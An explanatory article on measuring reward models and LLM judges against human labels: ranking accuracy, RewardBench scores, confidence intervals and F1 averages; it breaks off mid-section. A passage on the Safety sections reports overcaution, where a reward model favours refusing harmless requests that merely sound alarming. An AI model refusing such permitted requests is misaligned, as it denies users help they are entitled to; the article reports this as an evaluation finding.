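# Evaluating reward models with classification metrics and agreement statistics

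## What a reward model outputs and which human labels it is compared with

A reward model assigns a score, a verdict or a preference to a language model's answers, as a stand-in for human judgment. Training on text alone does not teach a language model which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Developers therefore ask people to compare or grade a sample of answers, then train or prompt a reward model to make the same judgments on answers that no person has read. To find out how well this works, they compare the reward model's output with human labels held out from its training. The result is usually a single number, such as accuracy, F1 or Cohen's kappa, and its meaning depends on what the model outputs and what the annotators recorded.

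Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the output, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers depend on problems with accessible correct answers. Reward models are used for the remaining tasks, where a reference answer is missing, expensive to obtain or hard to verify, such as judging whether a story is engaging.

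### What reward models are for

Reward models are best known for their use in training language models. The model being trained, called the policy, generates an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model can also help after training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 1.1, the user sees the one that scored 1.9. This selection does not change the language model. Developers also use reward models to build datasets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection sampling, in which a reward model ranks many answers to existing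 prompts and the best ones are used for further training.

Best-of-N sampling depends only on which answer the reward model scores highest. Filtering with a fixed cutoff requires scores that are comparable across prompts. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores can matter as well as their order.

### Numbers and verdicts

*RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with reward models, calls the two main kinds of reward model discriminative and generative. A discriminative reward model outputs a single numerical score. Its developers usually build it by replacing the part of a pretrained language model that predicts the next word with a small linear layer, which maps the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer to the score.

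A generative reward model writes text that includes its verdict. The most common example is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) instructed, and sometimes specially trained, to state a verdict. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, reprints an influential prompt that instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain itself briefly, and end with "A", "B", or "C" for a tie. Judges can also grade answers one at a time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates a pairwise mode, where the output is A, B or tie, from a pointwise mode, where the output is a score from 1 to 10. A judge may give a seemingly decisive pairwise verdict on two answers even when their average pointwise scores hardly differ.

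A reward model that gives yes/no verdicts can also rank answers if the user has access to its probabilities. *RLBFF* (2025) trained a language model to reply "Yes" or "No" given a prompt, an answer and a principle, and calculated the score as the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.1, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. Equal probabilities give a score of zero. Speed is a larger practical difference between reward models. In *RLBFF*, those that reasoned step by step before the verdict were about a hundred times slower than those that scored an answer directly.

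### From score differences to probabilities

Most reward models that output a number learn from comparisons, through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that answer A has score a and answer B has score b. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a human prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

With a = 2.0 and b = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. Training adjusts the scores to make the human choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the answer the human chose. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the human chose A and 1.70 if the human chose B.

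Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability, 0.82, as scores of 2.0 and 0.5, so the training data do not determine the zero point of the scale. A score of 2.0 shows that the model ranks an answer above another answer to the same prompt with a score of 0.5, but not that the answer is good. Raw scores from two reward models also cannot be meaningfully compared. When Malik and colleagues studied how different reward models treated the same answers, they first converted the scores to ranks because the score ranges varied so widely. The basic formula also has no way to represent a tie. Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half, which is a prediction that humans will split evenly rather than call the answers equal.

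*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the main alternative to training on comparisons between answers, which is to classify each answer separately. If the labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the model outputs an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, so a score of 0.9 can be interpreted without comparing it with another answer's score.

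### The forms of human label

Human annotators record their judgments in several forms, and each form needs its own rule for converting the reward model's scores into predictions that can be marked right or wrong.

| Form of label | What the annotator records | How scores become a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Which of two answers is better | The sign of the score difference decides: the higher score wins |
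| Pair with ties | Which answer is better, or that neither is | The sign decides, unless the difference falls in a "tie band" around zero |
| Best of four | Which one of four answers is correct or best | The highest score wins |
| Absolute label | Whether a single answer is acceptable | A score above a threshold counts as "acceptable" |
| Rating | A grade on a scale, such as 1 to 5 | The model's grade stands as it is, or a threshold or a subtraction turns it into one of the forms above |

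An LLM judge can skip the last column and state its verdict in the form of the label.

In a preference pair, the better answer is labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". These labels are often derived from more detailed ratings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 40,000 comparisons, three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators could not record a tie, although they could mark "neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most with one another, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. This could create a tie that no annotator had recorded. For example, judgments of −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. The released dataset includes these tied pairs,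 but Wang and colleagues left them out when they trained reward models.

According to Lambert, the most common practice with ratings is to keep only the direction of the preference. If one answer has a grade of 5 and another a grade of 2, the first becomes "chosen" and the second "rejected", and the three-point gap is lost. Ratings cannot be recovered from preference pairs. An annotator who sees two bad answers still picks one of them, so a "chosen" label does not mean the answer was good.

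When annotators can record ties, a reward model's comparison of two responses has three possible outcomes instead of two. Scores with many decimal places are almost never exactly equal, so the model needs a tie band, a range of score differences that count as a tie, before it can predict one. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the same problem with automatic scores for machine translation.

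Malik and colleagues use the best-of-four form for most of their benchmark. Each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets a point only if it scores the correct answer highest. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, against 50% for pairs. The form is also stricter than pairwise scoring. A model that scores the correct answer at 1.4 and the others at 0.9, −0.2 and 1.6 gets no point, although it ranks the correct answer higher in two of the three pairs that include it. LLM judges, which rated each answer from 1 to 10, tended to give several answers the same rating. When the correct answer tied for first, the scoring rule therefore gave half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie.

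Tasks graded pass or fail typically use absolute labels. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, used an LLM judge to decide whether answers were correct, and compared its decisions with human labels on 300 answers. At least two annotators labeled each answer "yes" or "no", and a majority vote settled disagreements, with a third annotator added when necessary. The judge matched the human label on 278 of the 300 answers (92.67%).

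That judge gave a verdict, but a numerical reward model gives a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for accepting an answer. A threshold of 1.0 rejects an answer that scores 0.4, while a threshold of 0 accepts it. A model trained only with the Bradley–Terry formula has no natural threshold because its zero point is arbitrary. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend tuning the threshold on labeled data separate from the data used to evaluate the judge. Otherwise the threshold may fit the quirks of the test set and make the judge look better than it is.

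### The confusion matrix and the base rate

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many items received each combination of human label and model verdict. The one below comes from a case in Collot and colleagues, in which an LLM judge looked for safety violations in 1,000 answers that already had reference labels.

| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label: violation** | 63 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 83 |
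| **Label: no violation** | 133 (false positives) | 784 (true negatives) | 917 |
| **Total** | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

The names of the cells depend on which class is called "positive", which is a matter of convention. Here it is "violation", so a false positive is an answer labeled "no violation" that the judge flagged, and a false negative is an answer labeled "violation" that the judge did not flag. If "no violation" were the positive class, the 784 true negatives would become true positives and the 133 false positives would become false negatives. "True" means only that the verdict matches the human label, which is itself a judgment and can be wrong.

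The base rate, which many papers call prevalence, is the share of items that carry a given label. For violations it is 83 out of 1,000, or 8.3%. It describes the test set, but it strongly affects some measures of the judge. For example, this judge agrees with the label on 63 + 784 = 847 answers, while a useless judge that never flagged anything would agree on 917.

Preference pairs seldom have this problem. The order of the answers in a pair is normally arbitrary, so the first answer should be better about half the time, and a judge that always picks it should be right only about half the time. Collot and colleagues therefore consider accuracy suitable for pairs but reject it for absolute labels with a lopsided base rate. Preferences in Wang and colleagues' data were almost evenly balanced, with a mean of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3. Distinguishing false positives from false negatives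 is also not useful in such data, because swapping the two answers turns one into the other.

A pair has a meaningful positive class when each of its two positions has a fixed meaning. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used human comparisons between a language model called Alpaca-13B and various opponents, and defined the positive class as "the human prefers Alpaca-13B". The base rate is then the share of comparisons that Alpaca-13B won, which may be far from one half, and it is useful to compare how often a judge errs when Alpaca-13B wins and when it loses.

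The form of the label therefore determines which measures are informative. For pairs in arbitrary order, and for one correct answer among four, accuracy captures nearly everything there is to report. Absolute labels need measures that treat the rows or columns of the confusion matrix separately, because otherwise a rare class hardly affects the result. When annotators can record ties, the matrix grows to three rows and three columns, and "tie" becomes a class with its own base rate. Ratings are ordered classes, so if the human gave a 5, a grade of 4 is a smaller error than a grade of 1, but a count of exact matches treats both errors the same.

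## Accuracy on preference pairs

Accuracy on preference pairs, also called ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a formal definition in which equal scores earn half a point. Let S be a set of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and let r be the reward model. Then

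accuracy = (1/|S|) × Σ ( 1[r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)] + ½ × 1[r(x, y⁺) = r(x, y⁻)] )

Here |S| is the number of pairs, the sum runs over all of them, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Five invented pairs show how the points add up:

| Pair | Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1 |
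| 3 | −1.00 | −1.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | ½ |
| 5 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0 |

The total is 3.5 points out of 5, so the accuracy is 70%.

Half credit for ties matters mainly for LLM judges, which often give two answers the same grade. If a judge ranks 65% of pairs correctly and 15% wrongly, and gives equal grades in the other 20%, its accuracy is 75% with half credit and 65% without. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely used benchmark for reward models, follows the stricter rule and counts a win only when the chosen answer scores higher. A model that gave every answer the same score would get 0% under that rule and 50% under the definition of Razin and colleagues.

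### Only the order of the scores counts

Pair 2 in the table counts as fully correct with a lead of only 0.01, and pair 5 counts as just one error with a gap of 2.5 in the wrong direction. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores within each pair, so doubling every score, or adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt, would leave it at 70%. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a fixed cutoff will work across prompts, or that the gaps between scores have sensible sizes for reinforcement learning.

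Ranking accuracy is closely related to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure for classifiers. The ROC curve shows what happens as the cutoff for accepting an answer moves from high to low: it plots the share of good answers accepted against the share of bad answers accepted. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn good answer scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, with equal scores counted as half. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, state it in this form:

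AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ × P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the good answer and s⁻ is the score of the bad one. A preference pair contains one answer of each kind, so the AUC within that prompt is 1, ½ or 0, the same as the points in the table. Ranking accuracy is the average of these within-prompt AUCs. For a prompt with one correct and three incorrect answers, the within-prompt AUC is the share of the three comparisons that the correct answer wins.

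AUC pooled across prompts can differ from ranking accuracy, which compares answers only within each prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 5 and 4 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The ranking accuracy is 100%. The pooled AUC compares each chosen answer with both rejected answers, and it is 0.75 because the chosen answer scoring 1 ranks below the rejected answer scoring 4. Pooling is appropriate if the user wants to apply one cutoff to all prompts. Ranking accuracy is better suited to best-of-N sampling, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

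### From pairs to four-way choices

Guessing scores 50% on pairs but 25% on a choice among four answers, so the same accuracy is a larger improvement over guessing in the four-way format. An accuracy of 70% covers 40% of the distance from guessing to perfection on pairs, (70 − 50)/(100 − 50), and 60% on four-way choices, (70 − 25)/(100 − 25). A score well below the guessing level means that the model consistently ranks answers the wrong way round. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on reversed preferences, and one scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, their four-way benchmark.

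A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would score the correct answer above all three alternatives in a four-way choice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, if its errors were independent. They are not, because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct answer. If the model scores that answer too low, several alternatives may outscore it. Errors also cluster on difficult prompts.

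A model that assigns random scores gets each comparison right half the time. It gets all three right 25% of the time, since each of the four answers is equally likely to have the highest score. If the comparisons were independent, it would get all three right only 12.5% of the time.

Pairwise accuracy only limits four-way accuracy to a range. An average pairwise accuracy of 90% means 0.3 lost comparisons per prompt. Four-way accuracy is then 70% if no prompt has more than one loss, and 90% if every prompt with a loss has three. A simple model with independent, normally distributed errors of equal size in all four scores gives about 78%.

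### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Before RewardBench, developers usually tested reward models on data held out from earlier RLHF projects, where disagreement among annotators limited accuracy to about 60–70%. Lambert and colleagues instead collected pairs with a checkable reason to favour one answer, such as a bug or false statement in the other. The benchmark has four new sections: Chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). A fifth, Prior Sets, contains about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets.

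The overall score is the plain average of the five section scores. Every pair within a section counts equally, except in two sections. In Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. In Prior Sets, four datasets have equal weight, although they range from 221 to 9,000 pairs. When the benchmark came out in March 2024, the best overall score was 81.5, from Starling-RM-34B.

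RewardBench 2 followed in 2025, and leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users of language models. Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that did not already appear in the benchmarks used to test policies.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | How the developers established it |
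|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Programs tested the constraint; people checked that the answers were otherwise comparable |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right result | Majority vote over language models' answers, then a manual check |
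| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that it should decline | A language model applied written rubrics, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question asked | The incorrect answers came from altered versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers | The developers wrote and checked the questions by hand |

Many of these labels came from programs or language models, so a RewardBench 2 score only partly measures agreement with people. The Safety domain also can't detect whether a reward model favors refusals too much, because each item combines one answer that declines with three that comply. A model that always scored refusals highest would get 100% there, even though it would misjudge answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The original RewardBench includes 250 pairs built on such requests.

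Ties has its own scoring rule because its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It gets further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "brown" 1.0. The model passes both tests, since green is 1.8 above brown and only 0.2 below red. If red scored 6.0 instead, the model would pass only the first test, because the gap between red and green (3.2) would exceed the gap between green and brown (1.8). Unlike ranking accuracy, the Ties score therefore depends on the size of score differences. It also doesn't measure agreement with people who marked two answers as equally good.

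The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. In Malik and colleagues' published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led with 84.1, ahead of LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b with 82.1. The leader scored 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. These results predate the language models of 2026, so they do not show how well today's best judges would do.

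### The same benchmark in two formats

Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5 in the results published with RewardBench 2. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested the same model on a pairwise version of the benchmark and found an accuracy of 90.1%. They split each four-way item into three pairs, each containing the correct answer and one incorrect answer, and left out the Ties domain.

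Leaving out Ties does not explain any of the gap. Gemini scored 81.1 on Ties and averaged 79.2 over the other five domains, slightly lower than its overall score. A difference in weighting explains a little of the gap. The accuracy formula that Lai and colleagues used counts every pair equally, so large domains have more influence. Weighting Gemini's five four-way scores by the number of prompts raises the average to 80.4%, which still leaves a gap of almost ten points.

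The change of format is enough to account for the rest. A four-way accuracy of 80.4% means that Gemini failed on 19.6% of prompts. In each failure, the correct answer lost to one, two or three of the others, so pairwise accuracy could be anywhere from 80.4% to 93.5%. The reported 90.1% would mean an average of about 1.5 lost comparisons per failed prompt. Prompting may also have contributed. Malik and colleagues tried asking judges to pick the best of four answers and asking them to grade each answer separately, and reported whichever worked better. Lai and colleagues had the judge write an analysis of two answers and then choose one. The two figures are therefore not evidence that Gemini became a better judge between the two tests.

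Scores in the pairwise version are also closer together. Most of the models that Lai and colleagues tested scored around 90%, which makes it harder to tell good reward models apart.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a sample of the prompts on which people might use a reward model, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n prompts is

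standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For an accuracy of 40% on the 160 instruction-following prompts of RewardBench 2, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160), or 0.0387. The interval is 40% ± 7.6 points, from 32.4% to 47.6%. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 2,300 prompts, because the error shrinks only with the square root of n. The approximation becomes unreliable close to 0% or 100%, when a model makes very few errors or very few correct choices.

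The standard error of an average over six equally weighted domains is one sixth of the square root of the sum of the domains' squared standard errors. For the top model on RewardBench 2, this gives an interval of about ±2.1 points around 84.1, if the Ties score behaves like an ordinary proportion. Instruction following, Math and Ties contain 24% of the prompts but contribute about 91% of the variance, so adding prompts to Focus would barely make the overall score more precise.

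The top-ranked model's score also tends to be too high. Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 reward models, and the one that ranks first among so many probably had some luck with the choice of prompts.

Accuracy can vary even on the same prompts. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, describes a user who ran one reward model three times on the same preference data. The user changed only the batch size, the number of examples processed at once, and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%. Part of the problem was how the software cut off long texts and padded short ones. After the RewardBench developers changed these settings and corrected the text format, the model's accuracy stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% across four batch sizes. The article puts the unavoidable error at 1–3% for most results. Small numerical differences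 can reverse a comparison when two scores are almost equal, as in pair 2 of the first table, so the developers began recording the average score gap along with the accuracy.

### Several comparisons from one prompt

The formula for the standard error assumes independent observations, but pairs split from the same four-way item are not independent because they share a correct answer. Outside Ties, RewardBench 2 has 1,763 prompts, which become 5,289 pairs. Lai and colleagues treated these pairs as independent, which gives an interval of ±0.8 points at 90% accuracy. If a model always got all three pairs from a prompt right or all three wrong, the interval would be ±1.4 points.

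Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, derive standard errors for data in groups, or clusters. Their method assumes that the clusters are independent of one another but allows any dependence within them. For accuracy on pairs grouped by prompt, it reduces to

standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ (cᵢ − mᵢp)² )

where N is the total number of pairs, p is the overall accuracy, prompt i has mᵢ pairs, and the model ranks cᵢ of them correctly. The formula compares each prompt's number of correct rankings with the number expected from the overall accuracy.

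If a model makes 30 errors in 300 comparisons, three for each of 100 prompts, the ordinary formula gives an accuracy of 90% ± 3.4 points. The clustered formula gives ±5.9 points if the model gets all three comparisons wrong on 10 prompts, and ±3.0 if the errors fall on 30 different prompts. Errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, so ignoring clusters usually makes a result look too precise. Hong and colleagues apply the clustered approach to F1 and other measures calculated from a confusion matrix.

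The cluster bootstrap gives a similar result by simulation. It draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, keeping all comparisons from a prompt together, and then recalculates the score. The spread of the scores over many repetitions estimates the sampling error. Li and colleagues used 100 repetitions to measure the uncertainty of a ranking of language models, and drew separately from each source of questions to keep each source's share fixed. For RewardBench 2, this would mean drawing separately from each domain.

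RewardBench's 984 code pairs come from 164 programming problems, each in six programming languages. A reward model that ranks a pair incorrectly in one language may make the same error on that problem in other languages, so clustering by problem is safer than clustering by prompt.

### Comparing two reward models

When two reward models rank the same pairs, they often fail on the same difficult ones. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this shared difficulty and can hide a real difference. A paired comparison uses only the pairs on which one model is right and the other is wrong. Let b be the number that only the first model ranks correctly, and c the number that only the second does. McNemar's test calculates

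z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 indicates a difference at the usual 5% level, provided that the pairs are independent.

Li and colleagues compared two reward models, a proprietary one from LM Arena and a public one from Skywork, on pairs with a clear human preference. On 200 pairs about specialist knowledge, the proprietary model was right 143 times (71.5%) and the public one 131 times (65.5%). The difference b − c is therefore 12, but the accuracies do not determine b or c. If c, the number of pairs only the public model got right, is 5, then b is 17 and z is 2.6, which is good evidence of a difference. If c is 35, then b is 47 and z is 1.3, which is too low to be good evidence. The result passes the usual threshold only if c is 12 or less. Li and colleagues call the proprietary model substantially better in every domain. The gap of 16.6 points on 195 coding pairs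 clearly supports this, but the 6-point gap on specialist knowledge is not enough to confirm it without results for individual pairs.

With clustered data, each bootstrap repetition can recalculate the difference between two models on the same prompts. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a paired bootstrap over 1,000 tasks in *ReFigBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild scientific figures as slides. Two set-ups differed by only 1.4 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.2 points. Both set-ups worked on the same figures, so differences in difficulty cancelled out.

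Hong and colleagues describe a noninferiority test for checking whether a cheaper reward model is nearly as good as an expensive one. The user decides in advance how large a drop would be acceptable, for instance two points, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that the cheaper model is good enough, since a comparison on a small test set may miss even a serious drop.

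All these methods need each model's result on every prompt, so researchers cannot apply them to a leaderboard that lists only averages. Lambert and colleagues released the scores of all the answers in their evaluation, so other researchers can run paired tests on them.

### What an average over domains hides

Two reward models with the same overall score can have different strengths. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 both scored 76.5 overall on RewardBench 2 and 41.9 on instruction following. But INF-ORM scored higher on safety, 96.4 to 89.5, while Claude scored higher on factuality, 82.7 to 74.1. A developer who wants to reduce false statements therefore has reason to prefer Claude.

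The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. With equal domain weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and finished ahead of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, Gemini would score 80.4 and the Skywork model 84.4. Gemini did better on instruction following and Math, which have few prompts, while the Skywork model was far ahead on Focus, the largest domain. Equal domain weights make one instruction-following prompt count about three times as much as one Focus prompt. Neither weighting is right for every purpose, but a developer who knows what kinds of prompts the reward model will be used on can recalculate the average with weights to match.

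A reward model with a high average can also fail within a domain. Starling-RM-34B, the original leader on RewardBench, scored 59.0 on Chat Hard. That section includes 134 pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. Starling ranked 31.3% of them correctly, more than four standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing, so it systematically ranked answers to the wrong question higher. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored only 65.8 overall but ranked 83.6% of the same pairs correctly.

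In the Safety section, the Qwen model correctly favoured refusals in 93.0% of pairs with dangerous requests. When the request was harmless but contained alarming words, it correctly favoured the helpful answer in only 41.6% of pairs. The model leaned towards refusal whether or not the request was dangerous, but an average of the two figures would make it look moderately good at judging safety.

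## Precision, recall and F1, and what averaging over classes does

With absolute labels, accuracy can be high even when a reward model fails completely on a rare class, so evaluators use precision, recall and F1, which are calculated for one class at a time. Many then average these figures over the classes into a single number. The same set of verdicts can give an "F1" of 0.57, 0.76 or 0.95, depending on the class and the kind of average.

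Suppose people read 1,000 answers and judge 100 of them unacceptable. A reward model flags 110 answers as unacceptable, and 60 of those flags are right. These counts are enough to calculate precision, recall and F1.

| | Model: unacceptable | Model: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: unacceptable** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Human: acceptable** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| **Total** | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

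The model agrees with people on 60 + 850 = 910 answers, an accuracy of 0.91.

### One class at a time

With "unacceptable" as the positive class, there are 60 true positives (TP), 50 false positives (FP) and 40 false negatives (FN).

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 60/110 = 0.545

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 60/100 = 0.600

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 120/210 = 0.571

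Precision and recall reveal two problems that the accuracy of 0.91 does not. A reviewer who checks every flagged answer will find that 45% of the flags are false alarms, and 40 of the 100 unacceptable answers will never reach the reviewer.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller of the two than their ordinary mean is. A model that flagged all 1,000 answers would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary mean would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

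F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall, with weights that depend on how often the model flags answers, even though the formula appears to treat the two equally. The weight on precision is the number of flagged answers divided by the sum of flagged and truly unacceptable answers. Here it is 110/210, or 52%. For a model that flags 400 answers, it would be 400/500, or 80%. Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, consider F1 a poor way to rank models partly because these weights vary from model to model.

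An evaluator who cares more about one kind of error can use a more general formula:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β below 1 favour precision and values above 1 favour recall. In the example, F_0.5 is 0.556 and F_2 is 0.588. Researchers rarely use a β other than 1. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) found only one such case among results on 2,298 benchmark datasets.

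F1 does not use the 850 true negatives, so its value depends on which class is called positive. With "acceptable" as the positive class, precision is 850/890 = 0.955, recall is 850/900 = 0.944 and F1 is 0.950. A model that flags nothing scores almost as well, with a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.947. An F1 for the common class is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a reward model can find bad answers.

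### Macro, weighted and micro averages

Averages over classes avoid the choice of a positive class. The macro average is the plain mean of the per-class figures:

macro F1 = (1/n) × Σ F1ᵢ

where n is the number of classes and F1ᵢ is the F1 of class i. Macro precision and macro recall follow the same pattern. The weighted average multiplies each class's figure by the class's base rate instead of by 1/n. The micro average first adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes, and only then applies the formulas for precision, recall and F1.

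| | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Macro | Weighted | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.545 | 0.955 | 0.750 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| Recall | 0.600 | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| F1 | 0.571 | 0.950 | 0.761 | 0.912 | 0.910 |

In the micro column, precision, recall and F1 all equal the accuracy. Each wrong verdict is a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the class the human chose. Summed over both classes, there are 90 false positives, 90 false negatives and 910 true positives, so precision and recall are both 910/1,000. The same argument works for any number of classes, as long as every item has exactly one label and one verdict. It fails if an answer can have several labels at once, such as "rude" and "false". With single labels, micro F1 adds no information to a report that already gives accuracy.

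In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) interprets macro recall as the probability that the model correctly classifies an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. It is better known as balanced accuracy, the measure that Collot and colleagues favour for LLM judges. Macro precision is the probability that a randomly chosen verdict is correct for an item drawn at random from those that received it. Macro F1 has no such interpretation, an objection that Vickers and colleagues raise. The 0.761 is the midpoint between the per-class F1 scores of 0.571 and 0.950, and a user who sees only the midpoint can't tell which class is weaker.

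Macro F1 exposes a model that ignores the rare class. The model that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.90, one point below the model in the example. Its F1 is 0.947 for acceptable answers and 0 for unacceptable ones, so its macro F1 is 0.474, which is 29 points below the example model's. (Its precision for the unacceptable class is 0/0, which evaluators usually count as 0.) Weighted F1 is much less useful here because it gives the rare class a weight of only 10%. In the example, it differs from accuracy by 0.002.

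*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to decide whether a language model's answers met criteria written by physicians. Against the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 such decisions, the grader had an accuracy of 0.945 and a macro F1 of 0.930. With only two classes, these figures imply that the F1 must have been about 0.90 for the rarer class and 0.96 for the more common one. The physicians averaged a macro F1 of 0.904 when compared with their colleagues. Few answers met the criteria about matching evidence to the patient, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the grader's score of 0.902 there rests on few positive labels. Macro averaging gives a rare class more weight even when there are few examples to measure it on.

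With two classes, macro F1 never exceeds accuracy, which helps identify a published F1 whose type isn't stated. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in second-language teaching, reports an F1 of 0.942 and an accuracy of 91.1% for its best judge, DeepSeek V3.2. Because the F1 is higher than the accuracy, it cannot be a macro F1 and is almost certainly the F1 of the more common class. If the verdicts were yes or no, these figures imply that about 72% of all items were true positives and about 19% were true negatives. The F1 of the other class would then be about 0.81 and the macro F1 about 0.88. That would put the judge about five points behind the medical grader's macro F1 of 0.930, although its published F1 is slightly higher.

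Two judges with similar accuracy can also differ widely in macro F1. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two older judges, PandaLM-7B and JudgeLM-7B, agreed with human verdicts on 65.8% and 66.8% of comparisons in one test set, but their macro F1 scores were 46.2 and 63.9. PandaLM-7B's macro F1 is so far below its accuracy that it must have done badly on at least one of the three verdicts (A, B or tie).

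A macro average can also be taken over units other than classes. *PaperBench* (2025), in which AI agents try to replicate research papers, tested its judges on five graded replications and macro-averaged over papers, so that each paper counted equally. The F1 of 0.83 for the judge it adopted is therefore not comparable with a macro F1 over classes. Averaging over papers keeps one long paper from dominating the result, but it does not give a rare class within each paper any extra weight.

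### Two formulas with one name

Even among averages over classes, "macro F1" has two meanings. The formula above takes the F1 of each class and then the mean. The other takes the means of precision and recall first, and then combines them:

macro F1 (second formula) = 2 × macro precision × macro recall / (macro precision + macro recall)

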